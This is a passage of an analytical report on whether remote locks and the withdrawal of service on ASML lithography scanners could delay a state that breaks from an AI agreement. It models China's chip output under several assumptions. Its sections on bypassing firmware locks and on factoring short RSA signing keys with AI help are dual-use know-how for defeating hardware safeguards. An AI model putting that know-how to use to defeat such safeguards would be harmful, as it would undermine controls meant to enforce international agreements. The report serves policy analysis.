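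All these locks were also fairly weak. The regulators' complaint says Deere wanted to steer repairs to its dealers, and cites company documents that describe the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. If a few thousand farmers bought cracked software, Deere lost only some revenue, so it had little reason to spend heavily on tamper-resistant hardware. The cases therefore show that small groups can defeat commercial locks in months. If ASML designed a lock to resist a government, with signed firmware and checks spread through the machine, it might last much longer.

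On the other hand, the attackers had far fewer people and much less money than a government would. Sick Codes was one man, and Dragon Sector did the work for a repair company. They also faced legal risk, as Newag's lawsuit shows. A withdrawing state could assign hundreds of specialists to the problem and pass a law to protect them. Those specialists would also have access to the rest of the machine and the people who run it every day, which Sick Codes lacked.

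### How far scanners differ

A new immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, and a withdrawing state could not buy another. A careless experiment on the wafer stage could wreck the scanner, so engineers would be more cautious than Sick Codes was with his displays. But they wouldn't have to experiment on the expensive parts, because a software lock sits in the control computers. They could remove those computers and study them on a bench, perhaps connected to a simulation of the hardware that the computers normally control. China has hundreds of ASML scanners. Sacrificing five would reduce its fleet by one or two per cent, which a government in a hurry would surely accept.

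A cracked copy of Service ADVISOR works on thousands of tractors at almost no extra cost, while each scanner might need its own visit from a team of engineers, particularly if ASML had given every machine a different key. If engineers took three months to find a way past the lock, and a team then took two weeks to apply it to each scanner and get it printing properly, twenty teams would need another 30 weeks to free 300 scanners. The first twenty scanners would be back in use after three and a half months, and the fabs would choose their best immersion machines to go first. These figures are only an illustration, but the first stage would probably be shorter if the engineers had started work before the state withdrew from the agreement.

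Once Dragon Sector had unlocked a train, the railway could put it back into service without any step closely comparable to recalibrating a scanner. A scanner that powers up and accepts wafers may still be useless for AI chips, because it also needs calibration data describing the small errors of its own lens, stage and sensors. If the bypass left these data intact, the scanner would print as well as before. If engineers had to replace a control computer or reinstall software from an old backup, they might have to measure those errors again. If the lock also kept the data encrypted, bypassing only the permission check would leave a scanner that ran but printed badly.

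The tractor case is somewhat encouraging for attackers, because the leaked copies of Service ADVISOR that farmers bought could calibrate injectors and turbochargers as well as authorise parts. ASML's calibration procedures are far more complicated, but a fab that does part of its own maintenance already has some of them. Even with the locks bypassed, restoring a scanner to multi-patterning accuracy without ASML would take skills that Chinese engineers may or may not have.

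A vendor can fix flaws in a machine only while the machine still takes updates. Deere and other manufacturers, for example, began fixing an earlier set of flaws after Sick Codes published them in 2021. Once a withdrawing state had disconnected its scanners, any flaws in the lock would remain, and the state's engineers would keep improving their methods for finding them.

### AI assistance and short signing keys

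Much of that improvement is likely to come from AI. To get past a software lock, an engineer has to turn machine code back into something readable, find which of its many checks stops the machine, and test whether a change gets round it. Dragon Sector did this largely by hand. AI models are now good at long software tasks, especially when success is easy to check, as it is here because the controller either starts or doesn't. METR, an American group that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That result covers software work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the firmware of an industrial machine, which may use unusual processors and have no public documentation. AI would also do less to speed up the physical work of probing boards and recalibrating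 a stage.

Still, a task that took a few specialists several months in 2022 would probably take less time today, and a state with large data centres could run many AI agents on it at once. A lock designed in 2026 to last through a breakout in, say, 2032 would have to withstand much better tools than Dragon Sector had.

AI has also weakened some of the signatures on which a lock might depend. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key contains a large number n, which is the product of two secret prime numbers p and q, and a second number e. The signer holds a private number d, chosen so that

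e × d ≡ 1 (mod (p − 1)(q − 1))

which means that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can split n into p and q can calculate d almost at once, and can then sign firmware or licences that the machine will accept as the vendor's own. The security of the scheme rests on the difficulty of splitting n, which grows with its length in bits.

From 2020 until September 2026, the longest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits. The record then rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896, both times with the help of AI coding agents, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic, who set the second record, said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre processors. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided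 by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One allows attackers to bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys together. The second would matter if a vendor had given each batch of machines its own key, because separate keys protect much less when an attacker can break them in bulk.

No public source shows which signatures ASML's scanners use, or whether they check signatures at all. Keys of 1024 bits were common in equipment designed in the 2000s, when the first immersion scanners went on sale, so an older machine might well rely on them. Newer equipment generally uses longer keys or other schemes, which these results do not break. A state leaving an AI agreement would be better placed than most attackers to factor a short key, because it would probably have the data centres to do it. It could also factor the key before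 leaving, since the public key has to be stored in the machine, where the fab's engineers may be able to read it. ASML could move its scanners to a longer key with an update, but it would have to replace the board in any machine that has the old key built into the hardware.

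## China's ability to run, repair and copy its DUV scanners

If China left an AI agreement and its engineers got past any locks ASML had put on the scanners, the number of AI chips it could make would depend on what those engineers could do without ASML. Running a scanner that already works is the easiest task. Repairing one with parts from other suppliers is harder, making an old one more accurate than it was when new is harder still, and building a copy is by far the hardest. A state that already has hundreds of scanners could make many AI chips just by running and repairing them, although most public argument about Chinese lithography is about copying.

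### How many scanners China has

Press accounts in 2026 often said China had about 1,400 ASML systems. The number comes from TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), an interview with Shen Bo, the head of ASML's Chinese business. Shen said the company would reach nearly 1,400 machines by the end of 2023, counting from its first delivery in 1988. The total includes measuring tools, which don't print chips, and presumably many old scanners that can only make simple chips. ASML doesn't publish a breakdown. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* presumed that fewer than 600 were lithography tools, apparently because of a mistranslation. Shen's 600 was the number of DUV machines ASML hoped to be able to build each year for the whole world. Liang and Hsiao's *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*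 says most of the machines may not be making advanced chips.

The other common figure, about 340 immersion scanners, says more about AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported it in October along with a count of 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips. Both numbers seem to come from a September analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a research group. The remaining 73 machines may be Nikon's, or ASML models that aren't accurate enough. (ASML also says it has built 340 EUV machines worldwide. The similarity is a coincidence.)

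Most of these "stockpiled" scanners are probably in use rather than in storage. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on the 343 machines for its advanced chipmaking, but takes the number from Shilov. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous writer who claims 30 years as a lithography engineer, gives an estimate of 350 in operation.

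Sales figures make a fleet of this size plausible. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML had sold most of its immersion systems to China. SpaceWar reports the committee's figures as 26 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion systems in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so a 70 per cent share would be about 91 systems. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the CTS analysis, gives a figure of up to 90 DUV scanners a year.

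If about 90 immersion scanners arrived in 2024, a quarter of the fleet is two years old. That matters for a breakout because a young scanner has most of its working life left and fewer worn parts to replace. The newest models are probably rare in China, however. ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines before September 2024, when the Dutch government also took over licensing for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

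Even so, in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) think China's DUV fleet will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, and the Chinese company Huawei packages several kinds of dies into AI accelerators.

### Running them without ASML

Chinese fabs know how to use DUV scanners. SMIC is widely believed to have made Kirin 9000-class phone processors for Huawei using DUV and extensive multi-patterning. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*, this meant lower volumes and less efficiency than in Taiwan or South Korea. SMIC already has a 7-nanometre process and engineers who run it every day, so it would not have to develop one after a withdrawal.

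But SMIC did all this with ASML on call. Shen told TMTPost that ASML's employees in China often got calls from customers at two or three in the morning and had to help at once. The calls suggest that scanners in production regularly have small problems that their owners prefer not to solve alone, though perhaps the fabs call because help is available and an idle scanner is expensive. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, predicts that the whole Chinese fleet would become "a depreciating asset" if servicing stopped, but doesn't estimate how fast it would lose value.

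A fab may also know less about its scanners than ASML does. According to @lithos_graphein, the machines produce data that even the fabs running them can't see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. If that is right, Chinese engineers would at first have to diagnose some faults with less data than ASML's staff have. But a team that had broken into the control software to remove a lock might soon find the hidden data too.

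A working scanner also needs photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Most of the world's supply comes from Japan, and ASML doesn't control it. Resist generally keeps for months rather than years, so a fab can't stockpile much. If Japan joined the cut-off, a resist shortage could stop a fab even if its scanners still worked, much as imported materials ran short at Fujian Jinhua.

Chinese fabs could very probably run their scanners for some months without the vendor, since they already do most of the daily work. How long they could continue after that depends on their supply of spare parts.

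### Repair with other people's parts

China has some advantages in maintaining its DUV scanners. In 2023 ASML had 12 warehouses and logistics centres in the country, along with a training centre and a repair centre. TrendForce has since reported on a new ASML repair centre in Beijing, meant to shorten the journey for broken parts. ASML's repair centres work with local suppliers and specialist repair firms, so some Chinese companies may have learned from ASML how to refurbish its modules.

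Scanner parts also trade outside ASML's control. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes fabs buying wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems for their immersion scanners through secondary markets. Some parts come from machines dismantled abroad, and others from suppliers working in regulatory grey areas. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, fit and calibrate the parts without ASML.

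This is better evidence than the Russian trade in parts for 25-year-old machines, because it concerns the immersion scanners that make advanced chips. But the Tom's Hardware account doesn't include the number of scanners repaired this way or any measurement of how well they printed afterwards. Parts from abroad would also become harder to get if the remaining members of an agreement acted against the dealers.

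Over a longer period China would have to make the parts itself, as it has for other tools. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who runs a research and advisory firm, said on a podcast quoted by SemiWiki that Chinese copies of etching machines from the American company Lam had become so exact by 2023 that the two companies' spare parts were interchangeable. As far as Allen knew, Chinese companies were trying to copy every foreign machine in the country. After a withdrawal, the maker of a copied etcher could use its own parts to keep the originals running. But an immersion scanner, unlike an etcher, has to position a wafer to within a nanometre while moving it at high speed, and nobody has reported interchangeable Chinese parts for the scanner's most precise modules.

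The laser is probably the easiest large module to replace, since immersion scanners already work with lasers from either Cymer or Gigaphoton. The best-known Chinese candidate is RSLaser, a Beijing company that grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has developed lasers with the right wavelength. There seems to be no public record of one running for billions of pulses in an ASML scanner in a production fab, so their durability is unknown. HardverFokusz.hu describes China's lithography development as still in its infancy. Even without a complete laser of its own, if RSLaser could rebuild the chambers and optics of the Cymer and Gigaphoton lasers already in China, it would remove the shortage that is otherwise likely to stop the fleet first.

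The projection lens seldom wears out, but a fab that ruined one would probably have to take another from a second scanner. Stripping some machines to save the rest works well for faults that occur at random, such as a dead motor or circuit board. If, for illustration, each of 340 scanners had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing some part that China couldn't make, about 34 would fail in a year, and a handful of stripped machines might supply most of the missing parts. Stripping helps much less with parts that wear at the same pace in every machine, such as the laser chamber, because the replacement would be about as old as the original.

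In October 2025 several outlets reported a story, which may well be untrue, that Chinese technicians had broken an ASML DUV scanner while taking it apart to copy it, and had then called ASML for help. TechSpot reports that Dutch engineers travelled to China and quickly saw what had happened. The story comes from one American commentator, Brandon Weichert. Wccftech found it believable, but noted that it named no specific source and that ASML had not verified it.

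Weichert's story, if true, shows that one team could not reassemble a scanner, which would not surprise people in the industry. Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist who warns that the slightest misalignment in an immersion scanner can set off a chain of errors. But repair crews rarely need to take the whole machine apart. They swap a module and recalibrate, as the independent engineers in the Financial Times report were doing. That report, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, is also secondhand, but it describes a year of work at several fabs rather than one day's failure.

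### Upgrading older scanners

The fabs that buy these parts also want their scanners to perform better. Under the rules Tom's Hardware describes, ASML may maintain its installed scanners but may improve their performance only within narrow limits, so the independent engineers make the larger improvements. A better wafer stage reduces overlay error by holding its position more exactly and vibrating less, and better sensors reduce it by measuring the wafer's position more accurately.

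Multi-patterning makes small gains valuable because the errors multiply. Suppose a chip has 30 critical exposures and 98 per cent of chips survive each one. The share that survives them all is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

If better overlay raised the figure for each exposure to 99 per cent, the share would be 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The fab would get a third more good chips from the same scanners. If the scanners slowly drifted instead, small losses at each exposure would compound in the same way, and the fab would get fewer good chips.

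This kind of upgrade makes multi-patterning less wasteful, but it doesn't let the scanner print finer lines in one exposure. Arguing for tighter controls, the American think tank CNAS (2025) writes that Chinese chipmakers have enhanced older immersion tools enough to make chips "uncomfortably close to the cutting edge". It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from new hardware rather than better process engineering.

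The upgrades matter here mainly as evidence of skill. An engineer who can fit a better stage to an NXT scanner and get it printing to specification can presumably also fit an ordinary replacement. If Chinese fabs can do this routinely, withdrawing service would hurt them much less than the vendors hope. But the skill may not extend to a fleet of hundreds if only a few experts can do it, on a few machines, with ASML still looking after everything else. The published accounts are consistent with both possibilities, though my guess is closer to the second.

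### Domestic immersion scanners

Several Chinese organisations have tried to build an immersion scanner. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest scanner maker, announced the SSA800-10W, for 28-nanometre chips, in 2023. Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei through the toolmaker SiCarrier, built another, codenamed Mount Everest, which SMIC has been testing since September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* calls the Yuliangsheng scanner the most advanced domestic DUV system. Analysts usually compare it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008.

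In July 2026, a Reuters story carried by Euronext (2026) reported that a third company, the little-known state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion scanners. ASML's shares fell by about 10 per cent in two days. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* adds that a state-backed Shanghai entity had brought together immersion teams from several companies. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

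Aishengna's machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres, or in theory even 5, with multi-patterning. Standard immersion optics can do the same in principle, so the claim is little evidence of the machine's quality. No one has shown the machine in public or published its overlay or speed. For comparison, Tom's Hardware cites 330 wafers an hour and an overlay of 2.5 nanometres for ASML's machines. ASML's best overlay figure is about 1 nanometre, and the 2.5-nanometre figure probably describes layers printed on two different scanners. At the end of October, Chiu judged that the domestic tools were not yet ready for production and wrote that leading chipmakers might receive one later in the year.

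Uptime, the share of time a scanner is fit to print, is just as important, and there are no public figures for it either. Suppose, hypothetically, that a domestic scanner prints 150 wafers an hour and is available 60 per cent of the time, while an ASML machine prints 330 and is available 95 per cent of the time. The domestic machine then averages 90 wafers an hour and the ASML machine about 314. At those rates, the 20 domestic scanners planned for 2027 would do the work of about six ASML machines, even if their overlay were just as good.

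A mediocre domestic scanner could still help a breakout. Many layers of an advanced chip don't need the best overlay, so a fab could print those on Chinese machines and save its ASML scanners for the difficult ones. But every scanner distorts the image in its own way, and layers printed on two makers' machines tend to line up less well than layers printed on one maker's. Fabs can correct for part of the difference.

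### When copies might arrive in volume

Forecasts of when China will produce immersion DUV machines at scale range from 2028 to the mid-2030s. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect high-volume manufacturing within two to five years of 2026, or between 2028 and 2031. They compared China with ASML using patents for light sources and lasers, which put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) starts from ASML's history instead and forecasts commercial-scale immersion machines in the mid-2030s. @lithos_graphein also thinks 2030 is too early.

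| Forecast or target | Basis | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025 roadmap | official target | before 2025 | before 2030 |
| UBS | patents | 2028 to 2031 | not within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | ASML's history | mid-2030s | late 2030s |

The official targets listed in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* are a reason for caution. China missed the target date for immersion scanners, and lithography had been a national priority since long before the plan that set it. According to HardverFokusz.hu's summary, CTS puts the gap between Chinese prototypes and series production at 14 years.

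Patents don't reliably show whether China can build a finished scanner. They record inventions, and UBS looked at light sources, one of a scanner's many modules. *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the heads of the toolmaker Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the software company Empyrean called for a joint national effort on lithography between 2026 and 2030. Their article claimed breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but, according to a press report on SemiWiki, described integrating them as an unsolved problem. The executives had a reason to stress the difficulty because they were asking for state support, but they also know this equipment from buying or building it.

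China may develop DUV scanners faster than ASML's history suggests, because a Chinese company can study working designs that ASML had to discover for itself. Low and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and the scale of state support, and they treat their dates as a starting point to be adjusted.

Part of the argument in *Lithography War* is commercial. @lithos_graphein writes that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs, so a Chinese newcomer has little chance while fabs can buy from ASML. That is a serious obstacle in normal times, but it would disappear as soon as ASML stopped supplying China, because Chinese fabs would have no alternative to domestic scanners.

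UBS's range seems possible for a scanner that fabs can use on easier layers, but early for one that can replace an NXT:1980i on the hardest layers. Production would also have to grow severalfold before copies could make up for the loss of the originals, because at 20 machines a year, matching the present fleet would take 17 years.

### What possession does not teach

Gilli and colleagues give a general reason to expect slow progress. They wrote about EUV, but most of their reasoning also applies to immersion scanners. A scanner's parts disturb one another. The laser gives off heat and the moving mask causes vibration, yet every other part has to stay within tolerance. Someone who copied each part perfectly would still have to make them all work together. ASML learned to do this over decades of tests, production failures and work with suppliers. Much of that knowledge was never written down,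 no single engineer has all of it, and buying a scanner doesn't transfer it.

Resists, masks and measuring tools outside the scanner are also tuned to it over years, so a country that replaced all of them would have to match them to one another again. Gilli and colleagues add that China has not caught up even with the immersion machines of the late 2000s. China has had foreign immersion scanners in its fabs for much of the time since then, which strongly supports their view.

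@lithos_graphein draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same machines. If ASML walked away, Chinese toolmakers could take apart hundreds of scanners and read the data that ASML now keeps to itself, which would show them how ASML improves its designs. A government willing to lose one $90 million scanner could have taken it apart years ago, so the hardware alone was evidently not enough to copy it. The data might help more, but nobody has tested that, and it depends on whether outsiders could interpret the data without the engineers who designed the sensors.

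CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be gained through reverse engineering and theft, from tacit know-how, which a machine doesn't reveal but experienced staff can bring with them. China has sought both. Arena Magazine's *Stealing Like a State* recounts how former ASML engineers at a start-up called XTAL took more than two million lines of software. But XTAL made software for preparing masks, which would help a fab improve its process more than it would help anyone build a scanner.

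According to The Economist, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. It had not made any working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to Defense Daily's *An Epic Failure and a Major Problem for NATO*. Most experts told The Economist that a fully functional machine could be a decade away. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* says that a copy also needs ASML's network of suppliers.

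The prototype is some evidence against the view of Gilli and colleagues, who expect recruits to help with components and subsystems but not to show how the whole machine works. This team had assembled a whole machine, but it had not made the machine useful, which Gilli and colleagues consider the hardest part. Colleagues can also pool what they remember, so hiring a team should transfer more knowledge than hiring the same people one at a time into different firms.

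The difficulty of integration is a much weaker argument against China's ability to repair its scanners, because ASML has already integrated every scanner in a Chinese fab. An engineer who replaces a worn sensor has to return only that part to a known state, with the rest of the machine still in place and identical machines nearby for comparison. Integration becomes hard again only when the new part behaves differently from the old one, as a Chinese wafer stage might if it ran slightly hotter.

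Gilli and colleagues extend their case to maintenance. An ASML support engineer trains for close to a year before working unsupervised, and they describe one who prevented a breakdown by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. But a year of training is a much smaller barrier than decades of development. Nobody in China has run an EUV scanner in production, whereas many engineers there have spent years working on immersion machines, some as ASML employees, and would know what an undamaged hose feels like. They would lack a replacement hose that met ASML's specification, though a competent Chinese supplier could probably make the cheaper parts to that standard.

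## How much delay disablement buys

A Chinese fab that lost ASML's support would probably keep printing chips for a while, with fewer working machines each month. How long this would delay a breakout depends on how fast the machines stop working, how long any lock lasts and how many AI chips the state needs. A simple model helps to compare these factors, but its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how a fleet of immersion scanners deteriorates without its vendor's support.

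### Four cases

Let W be the number of advanced wafers that a country's fabs make each month when it withdraws, and A(t) the share of their scanner capacity still working t months later. Output up to month T is W times the sum of A(t) over that time:

output = W × ∫₀ᵀ A(t) dt

Take W = 20,000 and a period of 12 months. If nothing interrupts the fabs, A(t) stays at 1 and they make 240,000 wafers.

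Suppose the vendors withdraw service and the share of capacity still working after t months is A(t) = e^(−t/12). Capacity then shrinks by about 8 per cent a month, leaving 37 per cent after a year and 14 per cent after two. Fabs that started at 20,000 wafers a month would make 20,000 × 12 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 152,000 wafers, in the first year. Some of the experts in ChinaTalk expect a faster decline than this, and others expect a slower one.

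China might also find or make enough substitute parts to keep 40 per cent of its capacity running indefinitely. Then A(t) = 0.4 + 0.6e^(−t/12), and the fabs would make about 187,000 wafers.

In the last case, a lock stops every scanner on the day of withdrawal and engineers take six months to break it. Service has also ended and there are no substitute parts, so the scanners decay at 8 per cent a month. The decay starts only when the scanners restart, because a laser that isn't firing doesn't wear out. The fabs make about 94,000 wafers.

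The table extends these cases to three years and adds a lock on fabs that have all the parts they need.

| Case | Wafers in one year | Wafers in three years |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| Service withdrawal | 152,000 | 228,000 |
| Service withdrawal, substitutes keep 40% alive | 187,000 | 425,000 |
| Six-month lock, then service withdrawal | 94,000 | 220,000 |
| Six-month lock, unlimited parts | 120,000 | 600,000 |

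After one year the lock has made a large difference to output, but after three years it has made almost none at a fab that is short of parts (220,000 wafers with the lock and 228,000 without it). Without substitute parts, the scanners can print 240,000 more wafers, and a lock that engineers eventually break only delays that printing. The lock and the parts shortage work best together. The lock holds back production in the first few months, when the scanners are still in good condition and the shortage has little effect, and the shortage then limits how much the state can make after it breaks the lock.

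This assumes that all the decay comes from use. Some would happen even while the machines were locked, since photoresist expires and experienced engineers leave. If all of it depended on time since withdrawal, a six-month lock would cut the first year's output to about 57,000 wafers and the eventual total to 146,000. Decay presumably depends on both use and time, but for lasers it depends more on use.

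### Bypass time, coverage and stockpiles

Starting from the six-month lock followed by service withdrawal, the next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Wafers in one year | Wafers in three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94,000 | 220,000 |
| Engineers break the lock in 3 months | 127,000 | 225,000 |
| Engineers break the lock in 9 months | 53,000 | 215,000 |
| The lock misses 20% of scanners | 106,000 | 222,000 |
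| The fabs have stockpiled 6 months of parts | 120,000 | 328,000 |
| Substitute parts keep 40% alive | 105,000 | 372,000 |

The time needed to bypass the lock matters most in the first year. Small teams took months to defeat locks on tractors and trains, so three, six and nine months are all plausible here. Over three years, the stockpile of parts matters far more, because an extra month of lock doesn't reduce the total number of wafers eventually made. Each extra month's worth of parts adds 20,000 wafers to that total by letting the scanners run at full capacity for another month before they start to decay.

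Coverage looks like the least important input to the model. About 20 per cent is a reasonable figure to test, because as many as 73 of China's 343 immersion scanners may be Nikon's. But the model assumes that every scanner stays on its own production line, whereas a government in a hurry would move scanners, or at least work, between lines.

An advanced wafer might need 30 immersion exposures, so 20,000 wafers a month would need 600,000. A busy scanner can make about 150,000 exposures a month, so in theory four scanners would be enough. Breakdowns, test wafers and machines reserved for particular layers might raise the number to 10 or 15. Even if this rough estimate is off by a factor of three, China has several times as many immersion scanners as it needs for its present output of advanced logic chips. Most of the others presumably print memory and less advanced chips.

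Coverage then becomes the most important input. If the lock missed 70 scanners, the state could in principle make all 20,000 wafers a month on those. Even if the lock covered every scanner, the state's engineers would need to free only about 15, which they would do well before they had freed the whole fleet. Service withdrawal also becomes weaker. If 8 per cent of the remaining working machines failed each month, a fleet of 340 would take about three years to shrink to 15. For most of that time, the state could keep its AI chip lines running at the expense of everything else.

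Reassigning working scanners to AI chips has limits. Without ASML's help, moving an immersion scanner to another fab and getting it to print accurately again would be slow, and a process tuned to one maker's machines may not transfer to another's. A shortage that affects every machine, such as one of photoresist or laser chambers, would also leave fewer good scanners to choose from. Still, much of the damage would fall on phones, cars and memory rather than on AI chips, so disablement would work more as punishment and less as denial than the four cases suggest.

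### How many advanced wafers China makes

Published figures for China's W differ by a factor of about three. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand* cites two people who put the country's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats this as a monthly figure for 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips. It also cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. That estimate covers a much wider group that includes 28-nanometre chips, so the 7-nanometre part would be smaller.

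*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures. It conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Capacity isn't the same as output, but idle lines probably don't explain the gap. SMIC was using 93.7 per cent of its capacity by the summer of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), although that figure covers all its lines and not just the advanced ones.

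The 20,000 figure has a source, but it is at the low end and will soon be out of date. China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

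Every result in the model rises in proportion to W, the fabs' monthly wafer capacity. At 60,000 wafers a month, a six-month lock followed by service withdrawal still leaves 283,000 wafers in the first year, more than the 240,000 that uninterrupted fabs would make at 20,000 a month. An agreement that had held capacity at 20,000 would therefore have limited first-year output more than the lock and service withdrawal together, and nobody could undo that limit by breaking software.

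### From wafers to AI chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, joins two large dies in one package. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that Morgan Stanley estimated a wafer has room for 39 of these chips. The bank put SMIC's yield at 30 per cent in 2025 and expected it to reach 70 per cent by 2027. Using the midpoint of 50 per cent for 2026 gives 19.5 working chips a wafer, so the 94,000 wafers of the locked case would give about 1.8 million chips.

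That may be generous. TrendForce puts the yield of SMIC's newer processes at around 20 per cent, and Tom's Hardware cites a similar figure from Bloomberg for the largest chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. The same wafers would give about 740,000 chips at a 20 per cent yield and 2.6 million at 70 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. At that average, 1.8 million Ascends are worth about 1.1 million H100s. (Nvidia's own output for 2026 comes to about 23 million by the same measure.)

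Huawei can't finish an AI chip without memory. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and sits beside the processor, to be the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can probably supply, and the rest depend on smuggling and on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. After a withdrawal, domestic memory at the 2026 rate would support about a million chips a year, which would take 51,000 wafers at 50 per cent yield. The six-month lock leaves 94,000 wafers, so locking only the logic fabs might not reduce the state's output of finished AI chips at all.

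A shutdown would also have to cover the memory fabs. It could do so at least in part, because the MATCH Act's restrictions on immersion machines also apply to CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT is still expanding, and in Epoch AI's model its wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory grow from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That growth requires new tools and people to install them, so withdrawing service might hurt a memory maker sooner than a finished logic line. Epoch AI expects the limit to begin shifting from memory to the performance of the chips themselves by 2028.

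### Stocks, switched production and other tools

A state can also prepare by stockpiling chips. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and used this "die bank" to keep up production while SMIC was still struggling. SMIC would need about 74,000 wafers to make as many at 50 per cent yield. Memory can be stockpiled even faster. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. A state could stockpile much more during the twelve months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, unless inspectors stopped it.

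Unfinished wafers would also delay the effect of a lock. Those that had already had their last exposure would no longer need the scanners and would still become chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of its wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC. This long cycle would also slow the state's recovery, because a wafer started after a six-month lock might not yield a usable chip until 14 months after the lock began.

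The state could also switch advanced lines from phone chips to AI chips. Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC made 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, or 84,000 a year. If the fabs had been making 20,000 advanced wafers a month in total and switched every line to AI chips, they would make 94,000 AI wafers in the year after withdrawal even with a six-month lock, more than in the year before. With service withdrawal alone, they would make 152,000. The switch would be easy to order, since Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese authorities already help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets. The switch would add less as the AI share of production grew, and Morgan Stanley expected 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027.

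Other machines could fail before the scanners, and a production line runs only as fast as its scarcest tool allows. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some equipment the company had bought might not go into production in 2026 because it had been unable to buy the supporting equipment. If Japan joined the service withdrawal, Japanese etching and deposition tools in China would begin to deteriorate along with the scanners. China makes good replacements, but ChinaTalk's analyst thinks it would struggle to build enough of them quickly.

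The model also counts every wafer as equally good, although drifting scanners would spoil more of the chips on each one.

### When a few months are worth having

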